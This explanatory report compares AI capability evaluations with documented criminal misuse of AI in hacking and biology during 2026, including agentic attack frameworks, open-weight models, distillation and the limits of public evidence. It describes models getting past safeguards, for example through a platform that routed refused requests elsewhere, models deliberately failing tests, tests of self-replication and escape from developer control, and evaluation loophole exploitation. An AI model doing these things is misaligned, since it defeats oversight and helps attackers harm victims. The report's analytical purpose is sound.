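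An effective attack can take hours rather than months to prepare. In SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used them to steal thousands of login details from others. The attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours, using a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents dealt with errors by themselves. CyberInsider notes that Google's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence new, but not the technique.

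How much experience the attacker had before those six hours is less clear. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the operation to TeamPCP, a group that had been attacking widely used open-source software since March. SiliconANGLE does not name the attacker and discusses TeamPCP separately. If SecurityWeek is right, the attacker may have had months of practice. The case would be much stronger evidence that current agents need little elicitation for simple, large-scale theft if a newcomer had carried it out.

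Google's reports also show how quickly attackers improved during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mostly described productivity gains in familiar work such as researching victims and writing malware. By May, the group was describing use on an "industrial scale". In September it had still seen no fully autonomous sequence from finding a flaw to exploiting it in a real attack, and a Chinese-linked group had tried to build an automated attack system but had not got it to work. Ten weeks later Google reported on exploit_agent, which carried out the whole sequence. An evaluator who had matched the effort of attackers known in February would have been well behind attackers by November.

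Most attackers are still not very good at drawing out a model's abilities. On 21 October, software makers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days, but Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

Only a few attackers need to find a good method for the others to benefit. If 200 groups each have an independent 1% chance of finding an unusually good way to use a model, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. Real groups copy one another, so they explore fewer ideas than this assumes, but copying also spreads a good method quickly. Anthropic found several groups using publicly available attack frameworks or software derived from them. An evaluation team has more expertise than nearly all of these groups, but it has to finish its tests by a deadline and then move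 on to the next model.

### The models attackers can get

Attackers and evaluators often work with different models. Apart from one case of distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no other misuse of Fable or Mythos, its strongest families of models. AISI had been testing Mythos Preview since the spring. That model got further than Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, so part of the difference between what models achieve in tests and in crimes comes from the model used rather than from how well anyone used it.

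Criminals wanted the stronger models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic also says that safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos will do for a hacker. The lack of known misuse is therefore better evidence that access controls and safeguards worked up to August 2026 than that criminals had no use for such models. Anthropic may also have missed some cases.

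Two models with the same name may differ, as AISI found with its two versions of Mythos Preview. A developer can change a model without announcing a new one, so a test result applies only to the version the evaluators had.

Some attackers avoid safeguards by running open-weight models. Google suspects that a Chinese-linked group ran such models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could see its prompts. Using them meant giving up some capability, because open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones. Attackers can also combine the two, as in the exploit_agent system, which used both leading models and models running on the attackers' own machines.

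Distillation may narrow the difference between evaluators and attackers. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy its models. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude Opus at the peak. That is far more effort than any hacker in the report put into one model, though the purpose was to train Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to attack anyone. If some of Claude's hacking ability passes into a model that anyone can download, criminals could use it without Anthropic's safeguards.

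When a model does better in a test than in a crime, the attacker may have used it badly, had a weaker model, or lost time to refusals. Evaluators could test these explanations by running the public version of the attacker's model in the attacker's software, then changing one thing at a time.

### Who gets more out of a model

Evaluators almost certainly draw more ability out of the strongest models than attackers do on self-contained tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. They get access earlier, face fewer refusals, and run the models with larger budgets than most attackers have thought to use. But their advantage over an attacker with the same model would be small, because a run at AISI's higher limit costs about $10 and the attacker can check the result and try again.

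Evaluators also do more than most attackers to find out what a model can achieve alone when they test it on long attacks against practice networks. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens and lets them work undisturbed, whereas most attackers intervene, lose patience or move to an easier victim. But AISI's scaffold is simple, so a group that spent months building software for one kind of attack could get more from the same model.

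Attackers probably draw out more of a model's ability than evaluators do on tasks where results improve over months, such as keeping malware hidden from a particular security product. GTG-20006 could test its tools against real products, keep every improvement and test again when the products changed. An evaluation that lasts a few days and ends with a score would not capture most of this improvement.

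Attackers also have more practice against live networks, where evaluators can seldom run tests. They often cannot repeat a failed attempt on the same victim, but they can use what they learn from each victim on the next. The extortion crews did this with models that were weaker and had stronger safeguards than those AISI was testing, so their results understate what the same methods would achieve with a stronger model.

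In laboratory biology, neither evaluators nor attackers can easily use the methods that work well in hacking. An agent learns within seconds whether a password works, but a person may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a protocol does. When testing takes that long, thousands of retries are impossible, and extra computing may add little if the model cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. Evaluators probably still have an advantage, since they can pay experts to judge the model's answers.

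## What attackers want and which tasks they never try

Attackers usually have no reason to draw out everything a model can do, even if they could. A criminal who wants customer records to sell uses the easiest method that works, then stops. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is keeps trying harder tasks to find the hardest one it can do. Reports of misuse therefore mostly cover tasks that somebody found useful, whereas test results mostly cover alarming ones. If no attacker has used AI for a task, the AI may be unable to do it, or nobody may have wanted it done.

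One of the extortion crews in Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how attackers can break in by an easy route. A French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched the code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. A second program supplied stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. These two sources gave the operator a way into most of the victims in the confirmed break-ins, so looking for an unknown software flaw would have been a waste of effort.

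Spies choose their victims more carefully, but they also look for an easier way in. The Russian group GTG-20006 wanted information from particular people, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, then used guests' details to decide whom to pursue further.

A rough calculation shows how strongly cost can favour easy victims. The hacker Fagerland watched paid about $50 for each website his agents broke into. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, cost $168, and every run succeeded. With $10,000, an attacker could break into about 200 weak websites or about 60 hardened networks. If weak victims are plentiful, a hardened one is the better choice only if it is worth more than three times as much. These figures cover only the AI, and a real hardened network would have defenders, who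 would make breaking in more expensive still.

But some hardened networks are worth far more than three times as much as a small website. At $168 a run, attacking a bank or a drug company would be worth the price, and a criminal with Astra's full abilities would surely try a few. Attackers' preferences therefore can't fully explain why such targets are missing from the known cases. Safeguards and limited access to the strongest models probably explain part of it, and successful attackers may also have stayed hidden.

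### ARTEX and the autumn of 2026

In November, Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes what attackers did once capable agents became cheap and easy to get. The agency linked the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September to "agentic offensive frameworks", ready-made scaffolds that connect an AI model to ordinary hacking tools.

The attackers mostly went after mistakes that organisations had been making for years. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists passwords accidentally published with a company's code, unchanged default passwords, services with no login, and badly configured systems. Some attacks knocked services offline, while others gave the attackers a foothold that agents or people could use later. According to Martin, the NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything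 it had seen.

The framework that attracted the most attention was ARTEX, which a developer in China published on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says attackers have used it since at least August. In some break-ins, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once.

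ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each attacker has to choose one. It works with leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of the attackers whose systems investigators examined apparently found a cheap model good enough. DeepSeek's low-priced Flash models were by far the most common on those systems. The FBI attributes this to the models' combination of ability and low price, and to the lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the work as security testing.

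The developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. By then other people had copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control pages between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. New control pages rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

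Many of the pages belong to researchers and professional security testers, and a page that moves to another server counts twice, so the number of pages is not the number of attackers. But the growth is so large that ARTEX must have spread very quickly. This growth also shows why a rise in attacks is a poor measure of progress in AI models. A free program that makes an existing model easier to use can lead to many more attacks without the model improving.

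People still pick the targets and supervise the runs in these attacks, according to a further FBI notice from December, which ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises. The notice gives no count of incidents, so it doesn't show how closely people supervise or how often they have to step in.

### Little that is new, or no need of more

One can read the NCSC's findings as evidence that AI adds little. The attackers exploited old weaknesses with common tools, and organisations could have stopped them with measures security experts have recommended for decades. On this reading, AI makes ordinary crime quicker and cheaper, and people who expected something more dramatic were wrong.

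The crimes could also be evidence that attackers did not need more capable models. If thousands of organisations leave passwords exposed, an agent that can find a previously unknown flaw has no advantage over one that can find a password. The crimes would look much the same whether the best models were slightly or enormously better than the attackers' cheap ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from the NCSC's remark that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. That was true of the tools, such as programs that scan a network, but Martin reports that the NCSC also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Compared with people, the agents worked faster, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from failed attempts. A person could have done each step, but few would patiently try every login page and password at thousands of companies.

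The NCSC's view of the leading models supports the second reading. A week after its post about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that this later post was about the two OpenAI models' success on Zero Energy, which the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability". The same agency had therefore reported that attackers were using old weaknesses and that the best models could do much more than exploit them. Both statements are true, because the first described what attackers had chosen to do with the models they had and the second described what the strongest models could do.

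The first reading is right about the attacks the NCSC saw, which still did real damage. It is wrong only when people use it to estimate the abilities of the best models. The second reading has a weakness too, because it fits almost any level of hidden ability. Someone who already believes that AI is extremely dangerous can always say that criminals haven't needed to show it yet. Only a test, or an attacker with a harder goal, can show how much more the models can do.

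Attackers with harder goals may well appear. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the NCSC said in November that Britain should prepare for such an attack, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. A state that wants to disrupt a particular power network can't move on to an easier one. If the network has fixed the familiar weaknesses, the state has to find another way in. Its attacks would therefore reveal more about what AI can do than many thefts from careless companies.

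Attackers also have less reason to hide when victims are easy to find, because a criminal with thousands of possible victims loses little when one of them notices. The NCSC found that the frameworks produced a lot of traffic and were easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be designed for stealth. Noisy attacks therefore don't show that the agents can't operate quietly, since the attackers may not have told them to.

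### Assuming that attackers think like analysts

Before any attack has happened, evaluators have to guess what attackers will want. A common mistake is mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume adversaries want what they themselves would want in the same position. Goldstein and Sastry call this mirroring and list it as one reason experts misjudge how people will misuse a technology.

In Goldstein and Sastry's encryption example, American analysts worried about Soviet spies when the real threat was criminals with something to hide. The analysts misjudged both who would use encryption and what they would use it for. Mirror-imaging is one possible explanation, since an intelligence service naturally thinks about what a rival service would do, but Goldstein and Sastry offer the case as an example of misjudgment in general.

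They also give a hypothetical example in which researchers test whether an AI model could help terrorists invent a new chemical weapon. Terrorists might instead use the model to plan an ordinary attack, asking about timing, locations and how to communicate. Or the group that wants help with chemistry might be a state with few chemists. A test of chemical knowledge would measure something real but miss both dangers.

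People who design hacking tests could easily make the same mistake. They tend to be skilled hackers, who admire difficult work such as finding an unknown flaw. That preference does no harm if the aim is to find the limits of a model's ability. But if they assume that criminals will try the same things, they are mirror-imaging, and may overlook dull tasks that criminals find very useful.

A Chinese dating-app company in Anthropic's report relied on one of these dull tasks, making small talk. It built more than 20 apps and filled them with AI personas that it passed off as real people. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy more messages when their allowance ran out. The company hired real people for video calls, which the AI personas could not do. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the model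 almost never refused. Keeping up small talk with 25,000 people is easy for a modern model and would hardly stand out in a list of dangerous capabilities.

Some people who misuse models want things that are difficult to make. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since the group returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Alongside its report on this and similar cases, Anthropic developed new tests of how well models can help develop conventional weapons. Known cases of misuse can correct evaluators' guesses about what to test, but only for uses that somebody has already tried and investigators have found.

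### Biology: many tests, few cases

In biology, evaluators have had to rely on such guesses far more than in cyber. They have tested models extensively because a biological weapon could kill a huge number of people, but there are very few known attempts to use AI to make one. Criminals who want money have little reason to try. Anyone who did try would also need materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't provide.

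AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes large gains on written tasks. The best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs on open-ended questions about biology, and almost 90% higher on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. AISI had some of the models' written procedures tested in a laboratory to check that they were feasible.

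AISI also ran the study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Their success rate rose by a smaller factor than their odds. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The study's margin of error runs from 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds, or a success rate of about 41% to 66% in this example, and even 41% would be a substantial gain.

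The evidence from practical work is weaker. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But keen participants may ask more questions and also work more carefully, so use of the model may not explain all of the difference. The 2026 laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices, but it also used models from 2025. Neither result is a good guide to what a novice could do with the best models of late 2026.

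Anthropic says its tests clearly put its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It can't say this about its current models, so it added stronger safeguards to the most capable ones before it had seen anyone use them to develop a weapon.

The biological part of Anthropic's September report contains five cases. The table shows how much the models helped in each.

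| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Edited descriptions of the research | Blocked the original request for help with a grant application |
| Bird flu | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
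| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and software for designing new molecules | Largely did not intervene |
| Toxins | Helped with computer-based redesign and wrote progress reports | Largely did not intervene |

The people in these five cases were working scientists who had hidden their location or purpose to get access to Claude. Their research could help either to treat disease or to cause it. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, so none of the cases is a confirmed example of misuse if misuse means deliberate harmful use. Anthropic presents them as evidence that such research is under way and that people connected with states use its models for it, but it does not claim that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

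The intentions of people who use AI for biology may be impossible to establish, even with full access to their conversations. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An AI company can't learn the purpose of such research by reading the messages of scientists who don't know it themselves. In cyber, however, there is little doubt about intent when an agent copies a stranger's database and demands money.

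The cases also differ greatly from the tests. Evaluators have concentrated on novices and on whether AI can supply the knowledge they lack. The scientists in Anthropic's cases already had training and institutional support, and several mainly wanted help with paperwork, data and design. A test of whether a beginner can handle a virus wouldn't cover most of what these users wanted, such as saving time on a grant application. Similarly, a test of chemical knowledge wouldn't cover a terrorist's questions about logistics.

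This doesn't prove that evaluators chose the wrong users. Anthropic picked five notable cases and was looking particularly at institutions linked to hostile states. In a separate search of 30 days of activity connected with such institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A lone novice would not appear in that search. Safeguards may also have stopped novices early. AISI took ten minutes to get around one model's biological safeguards but more than seven hours to get around those of a model released six months later, and it expects a novice would have taken far longer.

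The company can also lose track of requests its models refuse. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the scientists reached Claude through a platform that learned to send requests Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing, because the developers had described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Anthropic could see that its own models had given little help, but not how much help the scientists got from the others.

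### Goals no criminal has

An AI system pursuing its own goals might want things that no criminal wants, so some dangerous abilities would be missing from crime records no matter how many cases investigators collected. One example is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. Criminals don't need a model that can do this by itself, because they can download another copy of an open-weight model or open another account for a commercial one.

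AISI tests for this ability anyway, because a model that could copy itself might be able to escape its developer's control. Its tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and to keep their access afterwards. The tasks are simplified, so a model that passes them might still fail on the real internet.

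Criminals also have no use for a model's ability to fail tests deliberately, since they want the model to do its best. AISI found that some models could fail convincingly when told to. In its report on models up to October 2025, it had no evidence of models spontaneously copying themselves or deliberately underperforming.

Crime does provide some evidence about two steps an AI system might need to take to keep itself running. After Anthropic banned the platform that served the virologists, its operator returned within days and soon had accounts under new identities. The extortion crews kept their attacks going with an AI key stolen from a victim. But people wanted the access and organised much of the work, so these cases show that the methods work, not that a model would think of them or carry them out alone.

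An AI system with its own goals might also prefer the easiest route. If it needed money or computing power, it could use a forgotten password, as a criminal might, without needing the most advanced hacking skills that evaluators test for. The abilities that criminals already use could then be enough for the early steps toward its goals.

Staying hidden would matter far more to a model trying to copy itself than to most criminals. An extortion crew that gets caught in one network can try another, and it usually reveals itself anyway when it demands money. If a developer caught its model copying itself, the model might lose its only chance, so it would have reason to work slowly and leave as few traces as possible for months. The noisy attacks of autumn 2026 provide almost no evidence about whether a model could do that.

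## Which claims outsiders can check

The public knows about the Chinese-speaking hacker who attacked servers with DeepSeek only because his AI agent made a mistake. While carrying out a command he had sent over Telegram, the agent started a file server in his home directory, which put his whole workspace on the internet. Unit 42 found his target lists, attack scripts, access keys and the agent's session logs there. He had otherwise been fairly careful, emptying folders after use, limiting what Codex stored on his machine, and sending his Codex and Claude Code traffic through a proxy that made it harder to trace.

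This find is incomplete, even though most attackers leave much less behind. The hacker had deleted a file listing an unknown number of machines he had attacked in bulk, so his 460 or so known targets are a minimum, and nobody can work out how often his attacks succeeded.

### From an attack to a public record

A victim has to notice an attack before anyone can study it, and many victims who notice one don't report it. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay from June 2026, cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

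Investigators then have to find out whether the attacker used AI. This is easy with malware such as LAMEHUG, which requests new code from a language model during an attack. Anyone who takes the program apart can see how it uses AI. More often, investigators have to infer AI use from the style of the code or the speed of the attack. In May 2026, Google disrupted a criminal group's plan to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists the signs that AI had written the exploit, including explanatory comments like those in a programming tutorial.

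An attacker can delete such comments. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes VoidLink, malware that a skilled developer built with AI and that looked like the work of a professional team. Check Point could reconstruct what the AI had done because the developer's servers exposed internal documents. Someone with only the finished program would probably have credited a team of people. Forensic work is therefore likely to miss AI when a skilled person has used it well.

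Sometimes neither the victim nor the AI company can confirm that AI was involved. Researchers linked a flood of malicious packages on RubyGems, a library of programming components, to OpenAI's agents. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, RubyGems removed more than 500 packages but could not confirm that AI had written them. OpenAI had not verified the claims about malicious uploads.

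Investigators can also get the model's name wrong. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. A hacker who bought this access would have thought he was using Claude, and so would anyone who later searched his computer. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties caused a different problem by running the campaign for a month on stolen access keys. Switching between keys mixed the hacktivist's requests with those of the keys' real owners.

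Whoever holds the evidence decides whether to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". Anthropic decides what is relevant, so when it publishes little in a given month, outsiders can't tell whether there were few attacks or whether it chose not to report them.

Retelling can introduce errors too. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) has an AI-written summary that wrongly says the hacker's AI-driven attacks enabled data theft. Those attacks failed and he stole the data by hand, as the same entry explains further down. The summary also says that Western AI platforms refused to help him, but Unit 42 had confirmation of refusals only from OpenAI, and the Claude Code history it recovered contained little except connection checks. The MIT AI Risk Repository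 adds another step by using a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies on submitted reports, so a mistake in one report can end up in the statistics.

### Six sources compared

The June essay compares six sources of evidence about attackers' use of AI. The sources differ in who controls them, how much they show and how many attacks they cover.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Who controls it |
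|---|---|---|---|
| AI providers' logs | Exactly what attackers asked for, often with the context of the attack | Models that attackers run themselves | AI companies |
| Forensic work after an attack | Malware, system logs and occasionally the attacker's own files | Attacks that nobody notices or investigates in depth | Victims and security firms |
| Underground forums | What criminals buy, sell and think of AI | Skilled attackers, and most details of particular attacks | Anyone who can get in |
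| Public attack tools | Which techniques AI makes possible and how well they work | Private tools | Anyone |
| Defenders' use of AI | What models can find or break into in real systems | Attackers' own tools and, often, active defenders | Security and AI companies |
| Capability tests | Precise scores that allow comparison over time | Much of the mess of a real attack | Evaluators, developers and governments |

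Logs give the most detail, but an attacker can split the work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Combining logs with forensic work gives the most complete picture. Google Threat Intelligence Group did this for its May 2026 report, using data from Google's Gemini model and from break-ins that its Mandiant division had investigated. Few organisations have access to both kinds of evidence, and outsiders usually can't get either.

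Outsiders can read criminal forums, but these are a poor guide to the most capable attackers. Check Point found that forum activity comes mostly from less sophisticated users, while more capable ones leave far fewer traces there. Dupont and colleagues analyzed criminals' conversations from the first half of 2025 and found general skepticism about AI's usefulness for attacks, but that finding is probably out of date.

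Public tools are the easiest source to check, because anyone can download one and measure what it does with a particular model. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, keeps an index of 154 of them. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) reports that by November 2026, 14 had turned up in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven had links to confirmed breaches. Testing these tools gives a lower bound on what attackers can do, since the best groups probably have better ones. Developers of public tools may also become less willing to publish them. The developer of HexStrike-AI has already held back parts of it for fear of helping attackers.

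### Will attackers move out of sight?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* forecasts that defenders may lose much of their view of real attacks within a few years. Attackers would have reason to leave commercial AI services if open-weight models became about as cost-effective, if safeguards became too strict, or if most attacks did not need the best models. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no logs with an AI company. Under this forecast, the most advanced attacks would become harder to detect even as the total amount of data grows, so a rise in published cases would not refute it.

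Open-weight models already cost less than closed models on some hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cost an estimated $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek refused only occasionally, and AISI got past these safeguards with a few repeated attempts.

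In August 2026 the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that threat groups were turning to open-weight models to avoid safeguards, according to researchers from Accenture and Google. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, suggested that attackers prefer not to work where they might be watched. The popularity of DeepSeek's cheap models among ARTEX users is consistent with these accounts.

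But attackers don't always run an open-weight model on their own machines. The hacker Unit 42 investigated sent his requests to DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could presumably see them, as Anthropic can see requests to Claude. Whether outsiders learn of such cases depends on whether the company looks for misuse and publishes what it finds.

Some attackers have also stayed with closed models. Lawfare reported that the man who breached 14 companies used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It added that open-weight models sped up experts' work but could not yet run a fully automated campaign on request. Anthropic was still finding criminals and suspected state groups using Claude in the summer of 2026, but this is weak evidence against the forecast because Anthropic can't count the attackers who have left.

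A better objection is that AI agents leave traces that human hackers would not. The essay predicted that AI would help attackers hide, but so far agents have often exposed them. Unit 42 makes this point about the hacker's file server. The exposed copies of Cairn that Fagerland found and the thousands of visible ARTEX control pages are similar cases. These mistakes are easy to fix, though. If the agent had served its files from a separate folder, most of the hacker's workspace would have stayed private. The forecast therefore looks about right for provider logs but, for now, too pessimistic about what investigators can learn from careless attackers.

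### What 289 reports can show

Miessler also built *AI Hacking Incidents*, a database that held 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026. It goes back to 2023 and includes scams with faked voices and faces as well as break-ins. Each case has one of three grades:

- Confirmed (146 cases) means that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence, such as logs or recovered prompts.
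- Strong (110 cases) means that a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code.
- Suspected (33 cases) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or just the attacker's word.

These grades rate the evidence that an attacker used AI, not the evidence of how much the AI did. The database records the AI's level of autonomy separately, listing 25 attacks in which the AI ran on its own, 67 in which it was semi-autonomous and 197 in which it assisted a person. People can therefore still dispute how autonomous the AI was in a confirmed case, such as GTG-1002.

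A case can count as "confirmed" on an AI company's statement alone, even if that statement rests on logs that only the company can read. Of the 289 cases, 57 (about 20%) have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

Extensive news coverage doesn't make a case better established. AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists 34 reports about the GTG-1002 campaign, with headlines that range from excitement about the first autonomous espionage campaign to CyberScoop's emphasis on the human work involved. Reporters could question Anthropic and interview experts, but the evidence of what Claude had done still came from Anthropic.

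The DeepSeek case has better support. Unit 42 had the attacker's files, while OpenAI had its own records and had disabled an account it linked to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it. Part of Anthropic's account of the Russian group GTG-20006 also has outside support, because Microsoft had published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026. But agreement between two companies on how a group delivered its malware doesn't show that both had evidence of what AI contributed.

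The number of cases in the database rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. This increase can't show how fast attacks grew, because the count also depends on what share of attacks become public. For example, if there were 10,000 AI-assisted attacks in each of 2025 and 2026, but the share that became public rose from 0.8% to 1.77%, the count would still rise from 80 to 177.

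That share probably did rise. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?* attributes the surge in AI hacking stories partly to better models and partly to companies' greater willingness to test them and publish the results. Investigators who have read about AI attacks probably also look harder for signs of AI. Miessler assembled the database in the autumn of 2026, so he may have found recent reports more easily than old ones.

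The share of cases in which AI did the attack work is more informative. AI did this work in none of 27 cases in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 (16%) and 79 of 177 in 2026 (45%). More publicity for all attacks would not change these percentages, but more interest in AI-run attacks would. If AI did the attack work in 14% of all cases, published or not, and those cases were five times as likely as others to become public, they would make up 45% of the published ones. Still, an AI-run attack would also have been big news in 2024, so publicity is unlikely to explain the whole rise from zero.

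The study of 832 banned accounts has similar gaps. It covers only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Estimating how common misuse is would require the total number of banned accounts, an estimate of how many attackers went undetected, and the number of ordinary users. Bengio and colleagues found the same problem beyond hacking, with many documented cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

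### Tests that somebody else can repeat

Evaluators know how many times they tested a model, but no comparable figures exist for criminals' attempts. In its study of open-weight models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones. To check whether its choice of tasks and token limit affected the results, AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens. Each open model still matched the same closed models.

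Outsiders who know the number of attempts still can't repeat the test, because AISI keeps many of its tasks secret so that the answers don't end up in models' training data. If ten of the 70 tasks leaked, a model that could solve half of them without the leak would score about 57%, and the extra seven points would look like progress. Secrecy prevents this, but outsiders then have to trust AISI about how hard and how fair the tasks are. According to the June essay, no model could solve Doing Life, an unreleased AISI range, when Claude Fable 5 came out. Without access to the range, outsiders can't tell whether the models lacked the skill or the range had a fault.

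Outsiders also depend on developers for access to closed models. A developer decides who can test a model before release, and a second team may be unable to get the version that the first team tested. Anyone can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model, which makes tests of it much easier to check but also lets attackers work out of sight.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a result that others could repeat fairly cheaply. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, they publish the new code before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model and the fixes are public, so a skeptical laboratory could try the same thing without an AI company's permission.

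So far, different groups have mostly reproduced broad findings rather than exact scores. AISI found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, and Epoch AI later put the gap at six to seven months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Because three organisations reached similar answers, the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one test.

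The jump in hacking ability that Anthropic first announced in the spring of 2026 also has outside support. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found hundreds of flaws in well-defended software, and AISI then saw a large improvement on its own tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found similar ability in an OpenAI model soon afterwards. AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models. These results don't confirm every flaw Anthropic reported, but they are good evidence that the improvement was more than marketing.

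Developers' tests of their own models deserve less confidence when nobody else has repeated them, because the developer chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and which results to publish. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. A high score could therefore come from a fault in the test, and an outsider would need to read the records of the runs to check whether it did.

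### Who gains from a result

An AI company can gain by making its models look powerful, because customers and investors want powerful models. After Anthropic announced the flaws Mythos had found, critics questioned the company's motives, the importance of the flaws and whether smaller models could have found them. A company can also gain by making its models look safe. Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos makes them look safe, but outsiders can't check it because only Anthropic can search the logs. A report of misuse can make a model look both powerful and safe, since it suggests that criminals value the model and that the company catches them.

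A high score on a hacking test is good advertising for a model's developer, while a low score might spare the developer from adding expensive safeguards. A reader who suspects exaggeration when a company reports danger therefore has equal reason to be suspicious when it reports that a model is harmless.

Security companies have a more consistent interest in alarming people. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) both announced a shift to autonomous attacks and promoted Google's own AI defence product. Unit 42's report on the DeepSeek hacker ends with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. Victims may prefer to keep a break-in quiet or, if they can't, to blame an advanced AI when the attacker got in through a weak password.

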